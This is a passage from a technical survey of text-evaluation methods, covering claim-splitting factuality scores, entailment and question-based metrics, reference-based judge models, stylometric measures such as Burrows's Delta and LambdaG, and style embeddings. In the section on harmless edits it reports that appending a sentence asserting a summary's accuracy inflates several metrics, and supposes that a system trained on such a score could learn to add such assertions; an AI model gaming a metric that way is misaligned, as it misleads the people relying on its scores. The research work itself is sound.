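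A contradiction also counts twice, because B's wrong verb leaves one reference claim and one candidate claim unmatched. A program can correct for this by pairing the claims. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (Makaiová, Fajčík and Jarolím, 2025) scores each claim in one list against each claim in the other, then uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Unpaired claims score zero, which penalises a list for being too long or too short.

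The size of that penalty can decide which system scores higher. When GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 extracted claims from 60 Czech news comments, GPT-4o mini scored 45 out of 100 for matching the human list and Sonnet scored 41. When the researchers told the models how many claims to find, Sonnet scored 67 and GPT-4o mini 51. GPT-4o mini had led at first mostly because it listed fewer surplus claims.

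### Where claim splitting goes wrong

People don't agree on how many claims a text makes. When Makaiová and colleagues had two annotators list the claims in the same comments, the lists differed in length by about two claims on average, and a typical comment contained about three. Part of the gap arose because one annotator had misunderstood the task. But the number of claims is the denominator of both precision and recall, so even two careful annotators could give the same candidate different scores.

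*MedScore* (2025) lists the errors language models make when they split medical answers into claims. Some claims are invented, and others are too vague to check, such as "It cut deaths" with no mention of what "it" was. A claim can also lose a condition, so that advice for people with chest pain becomes advice for everyone. Redundant claims distort the score. If the splitter lists "The trial enrolled patients" as well as "The trial enrolled 240 patients", B's precision rises from 1/2 to 2/3 without any change to the text. Wordy text gives the splitter more chances to repeat claims, so style can affect the score at this step.

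Splitting too little causes the opposite problem. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found in its error analysis that checkers tended to accept a compound claim when the evidence supported only part of it. If B isn't split, its correct figure of 240 patients could lead a checker to accept the whole sentence.

Taking a claim out of context can also change its meaning. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of remarks by a man named John in a podcast episode about electric vehicles. The extracted claim left out the episode, and the evidence led to a different verdict on the claim than on the original sentence. The paper proposes judging a claim by whether restoring its context changes the verdict, because judgments of whether a claim is "self-contained" are subjective.

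Even splitting a text perfectly into claims loses the links between them. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built false stories entirely from true statements. In one original, Mike is violent, Amy leaves him, and she later goes out with John. The false version puts the outing first, so it appears to have provoked the violence. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to write such versions of 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books.

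The researchers then measured how often a true summary scored higher than a false one, where guessing gives 50%. FActScore, a widely used claim-splitting metric, got 50%. GPT-4o mini, the same model FActScore used for its checks, got 64% when it compared the whole summary with the source. Splitting therefore removed evidence the model needed. The researchers' own metric, DoveScore, also checks the order of events, and it did more than 8% better than the other metrics that work piece by piece.

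### Testing implication in both directions

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Two texts that make the same claims should imply each other, so a scorer runs the model twice:

- If the reference implies the candidate, the candidate has added nothing.
- If the candidate implies the reference, the candidate has left nothing out.

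Candidate A passes both tests if the model accepts its looser wording about cause. D passes the first test but fails the second, because the reference implies that the trial had 240 patients, but the size of the trial doesn't imply the result. B and E fail both, but the model should label B a contradiction and E "neither". The method separates omissions, additions and contradictions without splitting the texts. But one wrong claim makes a whole long text fail, so many metrics test entailment sentence by sentence or claim by claim.

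Babakov, Dale and colleagues (2022), in *A large-scale computational study of content preservation measures*, compared 57 measures on 19 collections of human-rated sentence pairs. They tested three standard entailment models, averaging each model's scores in the two directions. The averages had rank correlations with human ratings of 0.55 to 0.60 on paraphrases and 0.43 to 0.47 on style transfer. They then built the Mutual Implication Score, which combines an entailment model's internal results from both directions and has a final layer trained on pairs of questions from Quora. Its correlations were 0.61 on paraphrases and 0.54 on style transfer, compared with 0.42 and 0.41 for the best overlap scores.

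On style transfer, other neural measures that compare whole sentences did about as well as the Mutual Implication Score, whose results varied widely with the kind of style, from 0.69 for formality to 0.28 for sentiment. Sentiment counts as style only under the data-driven definition. A strict entailment test will probably reject sentiment rewrites that human raters accept as keeping everything but the opinion, so the low figure may be due more to counting sentiment as style than to the score itself.

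### Asking both texts the same questions

*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) set out the idea behind question-based scores: if two texts agree, they should give the same answers to the same questions. Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth (2020), in *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric*, applied it to references with a score called QAEval:

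1. A program picks out the noun phrases in the reference, such as "240 patients".
2. A model writes a question that each phrase answers, such as "How many people did the trial enrol?"
3. A second model answers the question from the candidate alone, or returns nothing if it finds no answer.
4. The program compares each answer with the original phrase, by exact match or by shared words, and averages the results.

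This measures recall, because every question comes from the reference. To find facts the candidate added, a scorer has to write questions from the candidate and answer them from the reference. QuestEval, another question-based metric, works in both directions, as *TRUE* (2022) explains in its comparison of factual consistency scores.

The questions have to cover the claims in the reference. Deutsch and colleagues wrote 801 questions by hand for 20 reference summaries and found that questions about noun phrases covered 91% of the pieces of content that human experts had marked, compared with 57% for questions about names alone. But noun phrases leave out verbs. In the drug trial, the available answers are "the trial", "240 patients", "the drug", "deaths" and "12%", but not "cut". The question "By how much did the drug cut deaths?" has no answer in candidate B, but if the answering model doesn't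 take the verb into account, it may return "12%", and B would get full marks.

QAEval also gives zero for both a missing answer and a wrong one, so its score doesn't distinguish omissions from contradictions. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) uses yes/no questions with "Unknown" as a third answer. When asked whether the drug reduced deaths, a model should answer "yes" from the reference, "no" from B and "Unknown" from D. Yes/no answers also avoid the need to compare phrases.

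Differences in wording can affect the score again when a program compares longer answers. "240 people" fails an exact match with "240 patients" and gets half marks for shared words. *LongSumEval* (2026) compares answers by string matching, ROUGE-1 or the cosine of their embeddings. All three have the same faults as on whole texts, although a short answer leaves less room for them. Q², a metric described in *TRUE*, uses an entailment model to compare answers instead. Deutsch and colleagues found that answering the questions and checking the answers were the weakest parts of QAEval. QAEval ranked summarisation systems as well as a careful manual method did, but was less reliable for single summaries.

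### Factual corrections and harmless edits

A factuality metric's score should change when an error is corrected, but not when only the wording changes. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested this on summaries that contained errors, each paired with a version that a person had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also used GPT-4 to rewrite the summaries in ways that should not affect the facts, such as paraphrasing, simplifying, reordering sentences, substituting synonyms, and adding an irrelevant sentence from the source document.

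The comparison covered six metrics. QuestEval uses question answering, and SummaC-Conv tests entailment sentence by sentence. UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained specifically to score text. ChatGPT-DA prompts a general model, here GPT-4o mini, to rate how consistent a summary is with its source.

QuestEval's and SummaC-Conv's scores did not rise meaningfully after corrections. Adding an irrelevant true sentence to the summary raised the scores from SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, often by at least as much as a real correction did. UniEval's and MiniCheck's scores also fell after negations that kept the meaning. One such edit changed a statement that an author "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day to say that the author "did not realize" it wasn't. Only ChatGPT-DA's scores consistently rose after corrections and changed little after the other edits.

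Arithmetic explains part of the rise in score when irrelevant sentences are added. If a summary has one true claim and one false one, adding a true claim raises precision from 1/2 to 2/3. Correcting the false claim instead would raise it to 2/2, so a sound precision score should reward the correction more.

Adding a phrase with no factual content, either "The document discusses" or a sentence asserting that the summary was accurate, raised the scores of SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by 0.1 to 0.15 on average. Arithmetic can't explain this increase. In one example chosen by the researchers, AlignScore gave 0.33 to a claim about the release date of the PlayStation 4, and 0.76 to the same claim followed by the assertion of accuracy. A system trained to maximise such a score could learn to add statements that its own output is accurate.

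Ramprasad and Wallace also trained a small classifier to predict human verdicts from surface features such as shared words, shared names and length. All six metrics did better on summaries the classifier got right than on those it got wrong. Even the better metrics probably rely partly on wording, or at least detect errors less reliably when the wording hides them.

### Seven edits to long summaries

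In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) repeated the harmless edits on longer texts. They used human-written summaries of 260 science fiction stories and 351 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and 100 answers drawn from several computer science papers. GPT-4o edited each text in seven ways: paraphrasing, simplifying, shortening, replacing words with synonyms, using a less varied vocabulary, introducing negations, and inserting an unrelated sentence from the source.

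Most of the six metrics limited input length, so the researchers compared each summary sentence with the most similar passages of the source and kept the best score. The largest shifts came from the court judgments. The table's third column gives the range of average scores across the five edits that only reworded or shortened the text.

| Metric | Original | Five rewordings | Unrelated source sentence | Negation |
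|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.80–0.86 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38–0.56 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.32–0.47 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21–0.37 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.07–0.11 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

Rewording affected MiniCheck and UniEval least. None of the five rewordings changed MiniCheck's average score by more than 0.03 or UniEval's by more than 0.04 on any of the three datasets. Paraphrasing legal summaries lowered AlignScore's average by 0.14 and SummaC-Conv's by 0.12. A developer who compared two systems with AlignScore or SummaC-Conv could mistake a difference in style for a difference in accuracy.

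The steep drops in score after negation are harder to interpret, because many of the edits probably changed the facts. When Mujahid and colleagues ran an entailment model over the edited summaries, it flagged 54% to 68% of the sentences in the negated versions as contradicting the original, compared with about 5% or less for the other six edits. The researchers point out that a sentence can look contradictory by itself while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. But in their printed example, the edit changes a statement that certain programs "learn from observations of fluid dynamics" into a statement that they do not, and a good metric should lower its score for that. Ramprasad and Wallace's example of the forgetful author is closer to a true paraphrase, so their result is better evidence that negation itself lowers scores.

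Steady scores are not necessarily accurate, since a metric that returned 0.8 for every text would have passed this test perfectly. Nobody rated the long summaries for factual errors. Averages can also hide opposite changes in the scores of individual summaries. When the researchers ignored the direction of change, UniEval and MiniCheck were among the least steady metrics on the science fiction stories, probably in part because negation changed their scores so much.

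### From source documents to references

Both tests compared a summary with its source document, which is a different task from comparing a candidate with a reference. Because a source is much longer than its summary, these metrics penalise only errors and additions, not omissions. Omissions do matter when comparing a candidate with a reference, since the two are usually about the same length.

Some of the edits would therefore affect the scores differently. Adding an unrelated but true sentence from the source should lower claim precision rather than raise it if the reference doesn't contain that sentence. Shortening should not change precision, but it should lower recall if it drops a claim. Problems with finding the right passage in a long document would mostly disappear, because a checker can read a whole reference at once.

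Claim and entailment scores for references are likely to be sensitive to wording too, because they use the same kind of component, a model that decides whether one passage supports another. Shorter passages would not stop that model from reacting to a paraphrase or an empty assurance. The scorer can measure the effect directly by rewriting the reference in several styles, having a person check that the facts are intact, and scoring each version against the original. If wording has no effect, the scores should all be close to 1.

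### Judge models with a reference answer

General language models were the most consistent checkers in Ramprasad and Wallace's test, and grading answers to questions is now one of their main uses. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave a judge model the question, a free-form response and the reference answer, and asked it whether the two answers matched. They measured the judge's agreement with the correct grades using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

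On mathematics questions, DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. Qwen3, with only 1.7 billion parameters, scored 0.97 with the reference. On science and general knowledge questions with answers in words, recent judges that had the reference agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another. When the strongest models judged without a reference, more than 80% of their mistakes came from accepting wrong answers.

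These results apply only to questions with a single correct answer. Chandak and colleagues removed all other questions, which cut their datasets by more than half. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that when a question has several correct answers and the reference lists only some, a judge tends to mark down the rest. Averaging several judges' scores doesn't help, because they all use the same incomplete reference.

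Some projects use a judge only where simpler methods fail. For search questions, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) first checks each answer for an exact match with a list of accepted answers. It sends only the unmatched answers to a judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, to catch correct answers that are worded differently.

Judges with a reference tend to be too strict about incomplete answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about legislation, a judge and human graders agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. The judge rejected another 10.8% that people had accepted, and accepted the remaining 0.9%, which people had rejected. In all, it rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct, some because they weren't specific enough. Factual agreement counts missing claims, so an underspecified answer does fall short of the reference. The problem is that "correct" and "incorrect"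 leave no label for it.

*Climate Finance Bench* (2025) added "incomplete" as a third grade for 330 answers about company reports. Under a lenient count that treated incomplete answers as correct, grades from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B both matched human grades about 84% of the time. Under a strict count, agreement fell to 69% for Claude and 54% for Llama. Both models were better at judging whether an answer was at least partly correct than whether it was complete.

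### When the judge disagrees with the reference

Factual agreement means agreement with the reference, even when the reference is out of date, fictional or wrong. A judge that corrects the reference from its own knowledge is therefore measuring something else. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judge models by replacing correct reference answers with false ones. Each question had one candidate answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. A judge that followed instructions would accept whichever candidate matched the reference it was given.

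GPT-4o graded 98.5% of cases correctly on a set of science questions with the original references, but 49.8% when the references were replaced with random ones of the same type, such as another person's name. Most judges' errors came from rejecting a candidate answer that agreed with the false reference. Random replacements can be absurd, as when the reference for a question about a goalkeeper names someone who never played football. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 8 to 22 points across four datasets with plausible replacements, which are more like outdated references.

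The judges' own knowledge caused the problem. When the replacement matched the answer the judge would have given, accuracy was almost the same as with the original references. The problem was also worse for established facts than for fast-changing ones, about which models have weaker beliefs.

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't remove the problem, and larger Qwen models were sometimes worse than smaller ones. But the weakness varies greatly between models, and some recent ones have nearly overcome it. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any dataset. On the science questions with random replacements, the accuracy of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, while that of the version trained to reason before answering fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%.

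Changing the prompt was less effective. A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 49 points to 34. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66, apparently because the reasoning gave it more chances to recall the true answer and use it instead of the reference.

Ramprasad and Wallace found a milder form of the problem in summaries. They gave GPT-4o mini Wikipedia articles altered to include false claims, each with one summary that matched the altered article and one that was true but didn't match it. The model scored the true summary higher in 3.1% of cases. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2%. Summaries of real news will seldom trigger this error, but it matters for fiction, studies of misinformation and facts that changed after the judge's training. Anyone scoring such texts can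 swap the answers in a sample of their own references and check whether the judge's scores change accordingly.

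## Can word counts and sentence patterns measure an author's style alone?

Stylometry measures writing style by counting things that people use whatever their subject, such as the word "the", commas and common sentence patterns. The aim is a score that doesn't depend on what the text claims. These counts separate authors well when there is enough text, but topic and genre still affect them, and one short answer contains far too few words to score.

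### Why researchers count "the" and "of"

Function words are the articles, prepositions, conjunctions, pronouns and auxiliary verbs that hold a sentence together. The sentence "The trial enrolled 240 patients, and the drug cut deaths by 12%" has four: "the" twice, "and", and "by". Wang (2026) explains in the survey *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* that these words occur in nearly every text and are frequent enough for a sample to give a reliable rate.

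Writers also use them mostly out of habit. Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar as a behavioral biometric*, argue that grammar relies on procedural memory, which stores skills and routines. One academic may always write "it is known that" where another writes "it is well established that", and neither is likely to notice. This is a theory about why the counts work, and the evidence that they do is much older.

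In 1963 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used function words to study the *Federalist Papers*, essays from 1787 and 1788 in support of the US Constitution. Historians disagreed about whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written twelve of them. Both men wrote about the same subject in a similar formal register, so content did little to distinguish them. But Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, and Madison hardly used it at all. Mosteller and Wallace combined the rates of many such words and concluded that Madison had very probably written all twelve.

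In a later experiment that controlled the topic, Baayen and colleagues (2002) had eight Dutch literature students each write nine texts on set topics in three genres. According to Wang, comparing the rates of 60 function words identified the right student out of two 81.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With 50 function words and eight punctuation marks, accuracy was 88.1%.

### Burrows's Delta

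Burrows's Delta, from 2002, turns word rates into a single distance between two texts. A program first takes the most frequent words in a collection and finds each word's mean rate and standard deviation, which measures how much the rate varies from text to text. It then converts the rates in the two texts to standardised values and averages the differences:

z = (rate in the text − mean rate) / standard deviation

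Delta(A, B) = (1/n) × Σᵢ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

Here n is the number of words on the list. A list of only three words shows the arithmetic:

| Word | Mean (s.d.) | Text A | Text B | z for A | z for B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 6.0% (0.8) | 6.8% | 5.6% | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| of | 3.0% (0.5) | 3.0% | 3.5% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| and | 2.8% (0.4) | 2.4% | 2.6% | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

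Delta is (1.5 + 1.0 + 0.5) / 3 = 1.0. Identical rates would give 0. No fixed value means "same author", so researchers compare the result with the distances to other writers. Standardising reduces the influence of the most frequent word. Here, "the" accounts for 63% of the total difference in raw percentages (1.2 of 1.9) but 50% of the standardised total (1.5 of 3.0).

A common variant, Cosine Delta, takes the cosine between the two lists of z values. For (1.0, 0.0, −1.0) and (−0.5, 1.0, −0.5) the cosine is 0, so the two texts have no similarity in which words they overuse and underuse. Evert and colleagues (2017) compared versions of Delta on 75 novels in each of three languages. They found that newer versions worked better mainly because they scale every list to the same length, as the cosine does. An author's style seems to depend more on which words are unusually common or rare than on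 how extreme their rates are. Other variants count word sequences. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Trigram–Cosine Stylometric Delta* (Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya, 2025) uses this approach to tell human diaries from machine-written ones.

A Delta score can be completely independent of facts. Candidate B, which reverses the drug trial's result, and candidate C, which is about schools, use "the", "of" and "and" at the same rates as the reference, so both get a Delta of 0, as they should on a style score. In practice, though, Wang reports that most versions of Delta identify authors best with the 1,000 to 2,000 most frequent words. English has only a few hundred function words, so most words on such a list are content words. Some of Delta's success with novels may therefore come from what the novelists write about.

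### How much topic the counts carry

Even function words carry some information about topic. Mikros and Argiri (2007) studied ten frequent function words in Greek newspaper articles by two journalists who both wrote about culture and politics. Four of the ten varied significantly with the topic. Halvani and Graner (2020), in *POSNoise*, trained a classifier to recognise a text's topic from its function words alone. It was right 56% of the time on news stories with four topics (guessing would give about 25%), 35% on questions and answers with ten topics (about 10%), and 70% on BBC articles with five topics (about 20%).

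Word counts and sentence patterns don't measure style alone, partly because different subjects call for different kinds of sentence. A personal story needs "I" and "was", and a comment on someone else's work needs "he" or "they". Burrows left personal pronouns out of some of his own word lists for this reason.

Sentence length is a weaker marker. In the Greek articles, the journalist who wrote the longer sentences on one topic wrote the shorter ones on the other. Average sentence length was about the same for both topics, so a check for an overall topic effect would have missed this reversal. The average also reduces a whole text to one number, which many writers will share by chance.

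Punctuation seems to depend less on topic than most markers do. In a test with forty British newspaper columnists, adding punctuation to a list of common words raised accuracy from 45% to 61%. But a magazine's editor may have chosen the commas, and Wang found no study devoted to how well punctuation habits stay the same across genres.

Part-of-speech patterns replace each word with its grammatical class, so "the drug cut deaths" becomes article, noun, verb, noun. This removes the words that reveal the topic, but it can also remove most of the evidence of who wrote the text. When Sundararajan and Woodard (2018) tested *Guardian* columnists on topics absent from the training texts, a model of sentence structure identified 24% of the authors and a model of character sequences identified 70%. Other researchers had better results with poetry on varied subjects, where models of sentence structure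 reached 78% to 87% and a model based on words reached 56%. Nini and colleagues think that grammatical classes are too coarse, because a word such as "of" is used differently from other prepositions.

Character n-grams, which are sequences of n characters including spaces and punctuation, capture function words, word endings, spelling habits and commas. In a comparison of 39 kinds of marker on the forty columnists, sequences of two and three characters did best. But character n-grams also capture topic. Nini and colleagues give the example of "f th", which occurs in "if the" and "of the" but also in "grief therapy".

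Bischoff and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on three-character sequences of text from fan fiction, then tested it on stories in which each author wrote about a fictional world that was new for that author. Accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6%, apparently because the classifier had learned features of the fictional worlds as well as the authors' styles.

The kind of sequence matters too. Sapkota and colleagues (2015) sorted three-character sequences by their position in a word. Of the ten kinds, sequences with a punctuation mark in the middle had the lowest accuracy (12%) when training and test articles came from the same source, but the highest (46%) across topics. Tests on a single topic can therefore lead a developer to choose the wrong markers for measuring style.

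### Masking the content words

Masking tackles the problem by replacing content words before any counting starts. The simpler technique, TextDistortion, keeps only the most frequent words of the language and turns every other word into an asterisk. POSNoise keeps a list of function words and set phrases, and replaces most other words with their grammatical class. Halvani and Graner compare the two on the sentence "Therefore we add another operator to erase this function." With labels written out, the results are:

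- TextDistortion: "* we * another * to * this *."
- POSNoise: "Therefore we VERB another NOUN to VERB this NOUN."

TextDistortion masked "Therefore" because the word was not frequent enough, even though using it is a stylistic choice. POSNoise gave higher accuracy than TextDistortion in 34 of 42 cases, which covered six authorship methods on seven collections of text.

In the drug trial example, POSNoise turns the reference into roughly "The NOUN VERB NUMBER NOUN, and the NOUN VERB NOUN by NUMBER%". Candidates B and C become this same string, so no score computed from the masked text can tell them apart from the reference. Candidate A becomes "They VERB up NUMBER NOUN, and NOUN VERB NUMBER% with the NOUN!", which is clearly different. Masking therefore keeps claims made in content words from affecting the score. Claims that depend on function words, such as "not" or "without", can still affect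 it.

The table shows how accurately authors were identified in two sets of tests that Wang describes. Stamatatos (2017) masked all the less frequent words, while Sundararajan and Woodard masked only names or only common nouns.

| Words masked | Test texts | Unmasked | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less frequent words | Same topic | 80.6% | 78.2% |
| Less frequent words | New topic | 66.2% | 75.1% |
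| Less frequent words | New genre | 39.4% | 58.9% |
| Names | New topic | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| Common nouns | New topic | 70.4% | 69.1% |
| Common nouns | Film reviews, no change of domain | 64.8% | 50.5% |

Masking lowers accuracy when topic helps to identify the author and raises it when topic is misleading. Names are the safest words to mask, while common nouns are harder to judge. The 14-point loss on film reviews may mean that reviewers could be identified by the films they chose, or that they had favourite nouns, which would be part of their style.

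Masking removes some of an author's style. "TV" and "television" both become NOUN, and the choice between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" is also lost, except for differences in the number and kind of words. A masked score therefore measures sentence construction but captures little of the author's word choice. Masking also leaves some information about topic. Halvani and Graner found that a classifier could recognise the topic of masked texts about as well as it could from function words alone, though its accuracy was up to 35 points higher on unmasked texts.

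### Genre and register

A change of genre usually affects the counts more than a change of topic does. Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues (2009) had each of 21 students write about six topics in each of six genres. A classifier identified the author 94% of the time when trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, but 82% of the time when trained on five genres and tested on the sixth. The design separates the effects of topic and genre, but the students were assigned what to write, so the figures for ordinary writing may well differ.

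An early study of common words found that one novelist's literary criticism differed from the same writer's crime fiction, while crime novels by different people looked alike. Register, the variety of language that suits a situation, can matter even more. Classifiers trained on classical Chinese texts by nine writers did little better than guessing on the same writers' modern vernacular texts.

The linguist Jack Grieve (2023) goes further and argues that stylometry detects differences in register. He compared two columnists of similar background at the same newspaper. One told stories about past events, while the other explained and argued, using longer noun phrases. These differences led to the differences in their function words. On Grieve's account, authors' counts differ because each author uses a slightly different register for the same task.

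Whether a style score should respond to register depends on the task. It should if the candidate is meant to match the reference in formality and genre. But if the style sample consists of someone's private letters and the candidate is a business report, the report will score lower even if that person wrote it. Using a sample in the same genre as the candidate avoids most of this problem. When the sample is in a different genre, comparing the person's real writing in both genres, if any survives, would show how much of the distance comes from genre alone.

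### Grammar models of individual authors

Newer methods look at function words in context instead of counting them separately. LambdaG, the method that Nini and colleagues introduced, tests whether a known author wrote a disputed text:

1. It masks all the texts with POSNoise.
2. It trains a small language model on the author's known writing, which learns how likely each word or label is after up to nine preceding ones in the sentence.
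3. It trains many reference models in the same way, each on the same number of sentences drawn at random from other writers.
4. For each word or label t in the disputed text, it compares the probabilities under the author's model and the r reference models, and adds up the results.

score(t) = (1/r) × Σⱼ log [ P(t | preceding words; author) / P(t | preceding words; reference j) ]

Suppose a masked sentence reads "The NOUN VERB over the NOUN". If the author's model gives "over" a probability of 0.04 and every reference model gives it 0.01, the word adds log₁₀ 4, or about 0.6. A sequence that everybody uses, such as "of the", adds almost nothing. Because the total is a sum over words, an analyst can see which phrases produced it.

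Nini and colleagues tested LambdaG on twelve collections. Half of the cases in each paired texts by the same author, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. LambdaG was the most accurate of eight methods on seven of the twelve collections. The lengths in the table are average token counts, including punctuation marks.

| Collection | Known text | Disputed text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 592 | 754 | 95.5% |
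| Amazon reviews | 860 | 868 | 92.1% |
| Business emails | 763 | 882 | 90.6% |
| Questions and answers, topics differ | 2,306 | 2,114 | 87.3% |
| Scientific papers | 1,479 | 2,492 | 78.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 139 | 167 | 76.5% |
| News articles | 680 | 942 | 70.5% |

The question-and-answer posts are the best test of style alone, because the researchers built that collection so that topic would not reveal the author. LambdaG still did well on them, although a simpler classifier that compared counts from masked texts reached 93.9%. Scientific papers gave poor results despite their length, probably because academic conventions leave writers fewer choices.

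Masking raised LambdaG's accuracy on all twelve collections, by 0.5 to 8 points. Replacing the grammatical labels with asterisks made little difference, so most of the information about the author must have come from the function words and punctuation that masking leaves in place.

LambdaG's accuracy also depends on its reference writers. Its accuracy on chat logs fell by 27 points when the reference models were trained on scientific papers. Reference reviews from another website worked nearly as well as reviews from the same one. An older technique, the Impostors Method, fell from 92% to 54% on chat logs when its comparison texts were business emails or academic articles.

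Another weakness of LambdaG is that it treats each repeat of a habit as new evidence, as Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026) point out in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*. They describe how Jamie Starbuck, who impersonated his wife Debbie in writing, noticed her fondness for semicolons and used even more of them than she did. Under LambdaG, every extra semicolon could make the imitation look more genuine. Burrows's Delta would treat the excess as a difference from Debbie's style, because it measures both overuse and underuse.

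Barlow and colleagues suggest multiplying LambdaG's score by the share of tokens that occur only once in the masked text, which shrinks the scores of repetitive texts. They tested this correction on genuine writing but not on impersonations. Machines don't usually imitate a writer by crude exaggeration, and the title of a 2026 paper states the result for their more typical imitations: *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*.

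### How much text a score needs

A short text gives unreliable rates, and a little arithmetic shows how unreliable. If an author uses "the" for a share p of all words, the rate in a sample of N words will typically miss p by

error = √( p × (1 − p) / N )

This treats each word as an independent draw, which is only roughly true of real sentences. For "the", with p = 6% and a standard deviation between texts of 0.8 points, it gives:

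| Words in the sample | Typical error | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.9 points | 8.6 |
| 100 | 2.4 points | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 points | 0.9 |
| 5,000 | 0.34 points | 0.4 |

In a 1,000-word text, chance changes the rate about as much as a typical difference between texts does. A longer word list doesn't cancel these errors, because Delta adds up absolute differences, so an error in either direction increases the distance.

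Eder (2015) found a similar limit by drawing samples of different sizes from real books. Reliable attribution required about 5,000 words for novels in English, German, Polish and Hungarian, and about 2,500 for Latin prose. With samples of 1,000 words, more than 60% of attributions were wrong.

Deciding whether two texts share an author can take less text than picking one author from many. On a German benchmark, F1 for this task rose from about 0.78 at 25 words to nearly 1 at 900. Answering "same author" every time gives an F1 of 0.67 when half of the pairs match, so 0.78 is less impressive than it looks. Picking the right author also gets harder as the number of candidates grows. In one collection, a method based on three-character sequences identified the right author about 80% of the time with two candidates and 11% of the time with 145.

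Grammar models reduce the amount of text needed, but they still perform poorly with very little. Barlow and colleagues tested LambdaG using an error measure that is 0 for a perfect system and 1 for an uninformative one. On text messages, with only 100 tokens of known writing, the error was above 0.9 for two ways of scaling the scores and above 1 for their repetition correction. With 500 tokens of known tweets, the error for the corrected scores was at most 0.39. With 9,500 tokens each of known and disputed email, the error was about 0.05.

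Candidate A is a single sentence with one "the" where the reference has two, and the same rates of "of" and "and". That one-word difference gives it a Delta of 3.5 on the three-word list, compared with 1.0 for the two texts in the worked example. If A ended in "with this drug" instead of "with the drug", its Delta would double to 6.9, although its tone would hardly change.

Wang notes that combining an author's writings into one profile makes the estimates steadier and can make up for short texts. A developer could join 50 answers of 100 words from one system and compare the resulting 5,000 words with a sample of similar length by the target author. The developer could also measure the distance between two separate samples of the author's own writing, each of that length, to see how small a distance the system could be expected to reach. Because the pooled comparison measures the system's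 average style, it could miss a single answer in quite the wrong voice.

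## Do learned style embeddings ignore what a text is about?

A style embedding comes from a neural network that learns its own markers of style instead of counting words from a researcher's list. Most of these embeddings still vary with topic. Training on texts with matched content reduces this effect but also makes the embeddings worse at some tasks, such as finding an author's other writing in a large collection.

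### How topic becomes a shortcut

Nobody has to label the style of the training texts, because usernames already show which texts share an author. A common method takes three texts at a time: an anchor, a positive by the same author and a negative by someone else. Training reduces

loss = max(0, d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + m)

where d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a margin. With m = 0.5, distances of 0.3 to the positive and 0.6 to the negative give a loss of 0.2, so training pulls the positive closer and pushes the negative away. The loss reaches zero once the negative is at least 0.5 further away than the positive.

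This formula rewards anything that tells authors apart. People return to the same subjects, so someone who posts about marathon training today will probably do so again next week, while a random stranger's post will probably be about something else. The network can lower its loss just by learning to recognise posts about running.

Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, measured this effect on Reddit posts. They trained versions of the same network that differed in whether the different-author texts came from anywhere in the data, the same forum, or the same conversation. They then tested each version on all three kinds of pair. The scores are AUC values, the probability that a same-author pair gets a higher similarity than a different-author pair. Guessing gives 0.5.

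| Different-author texts in training | Test: from anywhere | Test: same forum | Test: same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| From anywhere | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Same forum | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Same conversation | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The version with no content control got the highest score in the table, 0.79, but its advantage over chance shrank by nearly three quarters when both authors were discussing the same thing. A developer who chose by the highest score alone would pick the model that captured style least well.

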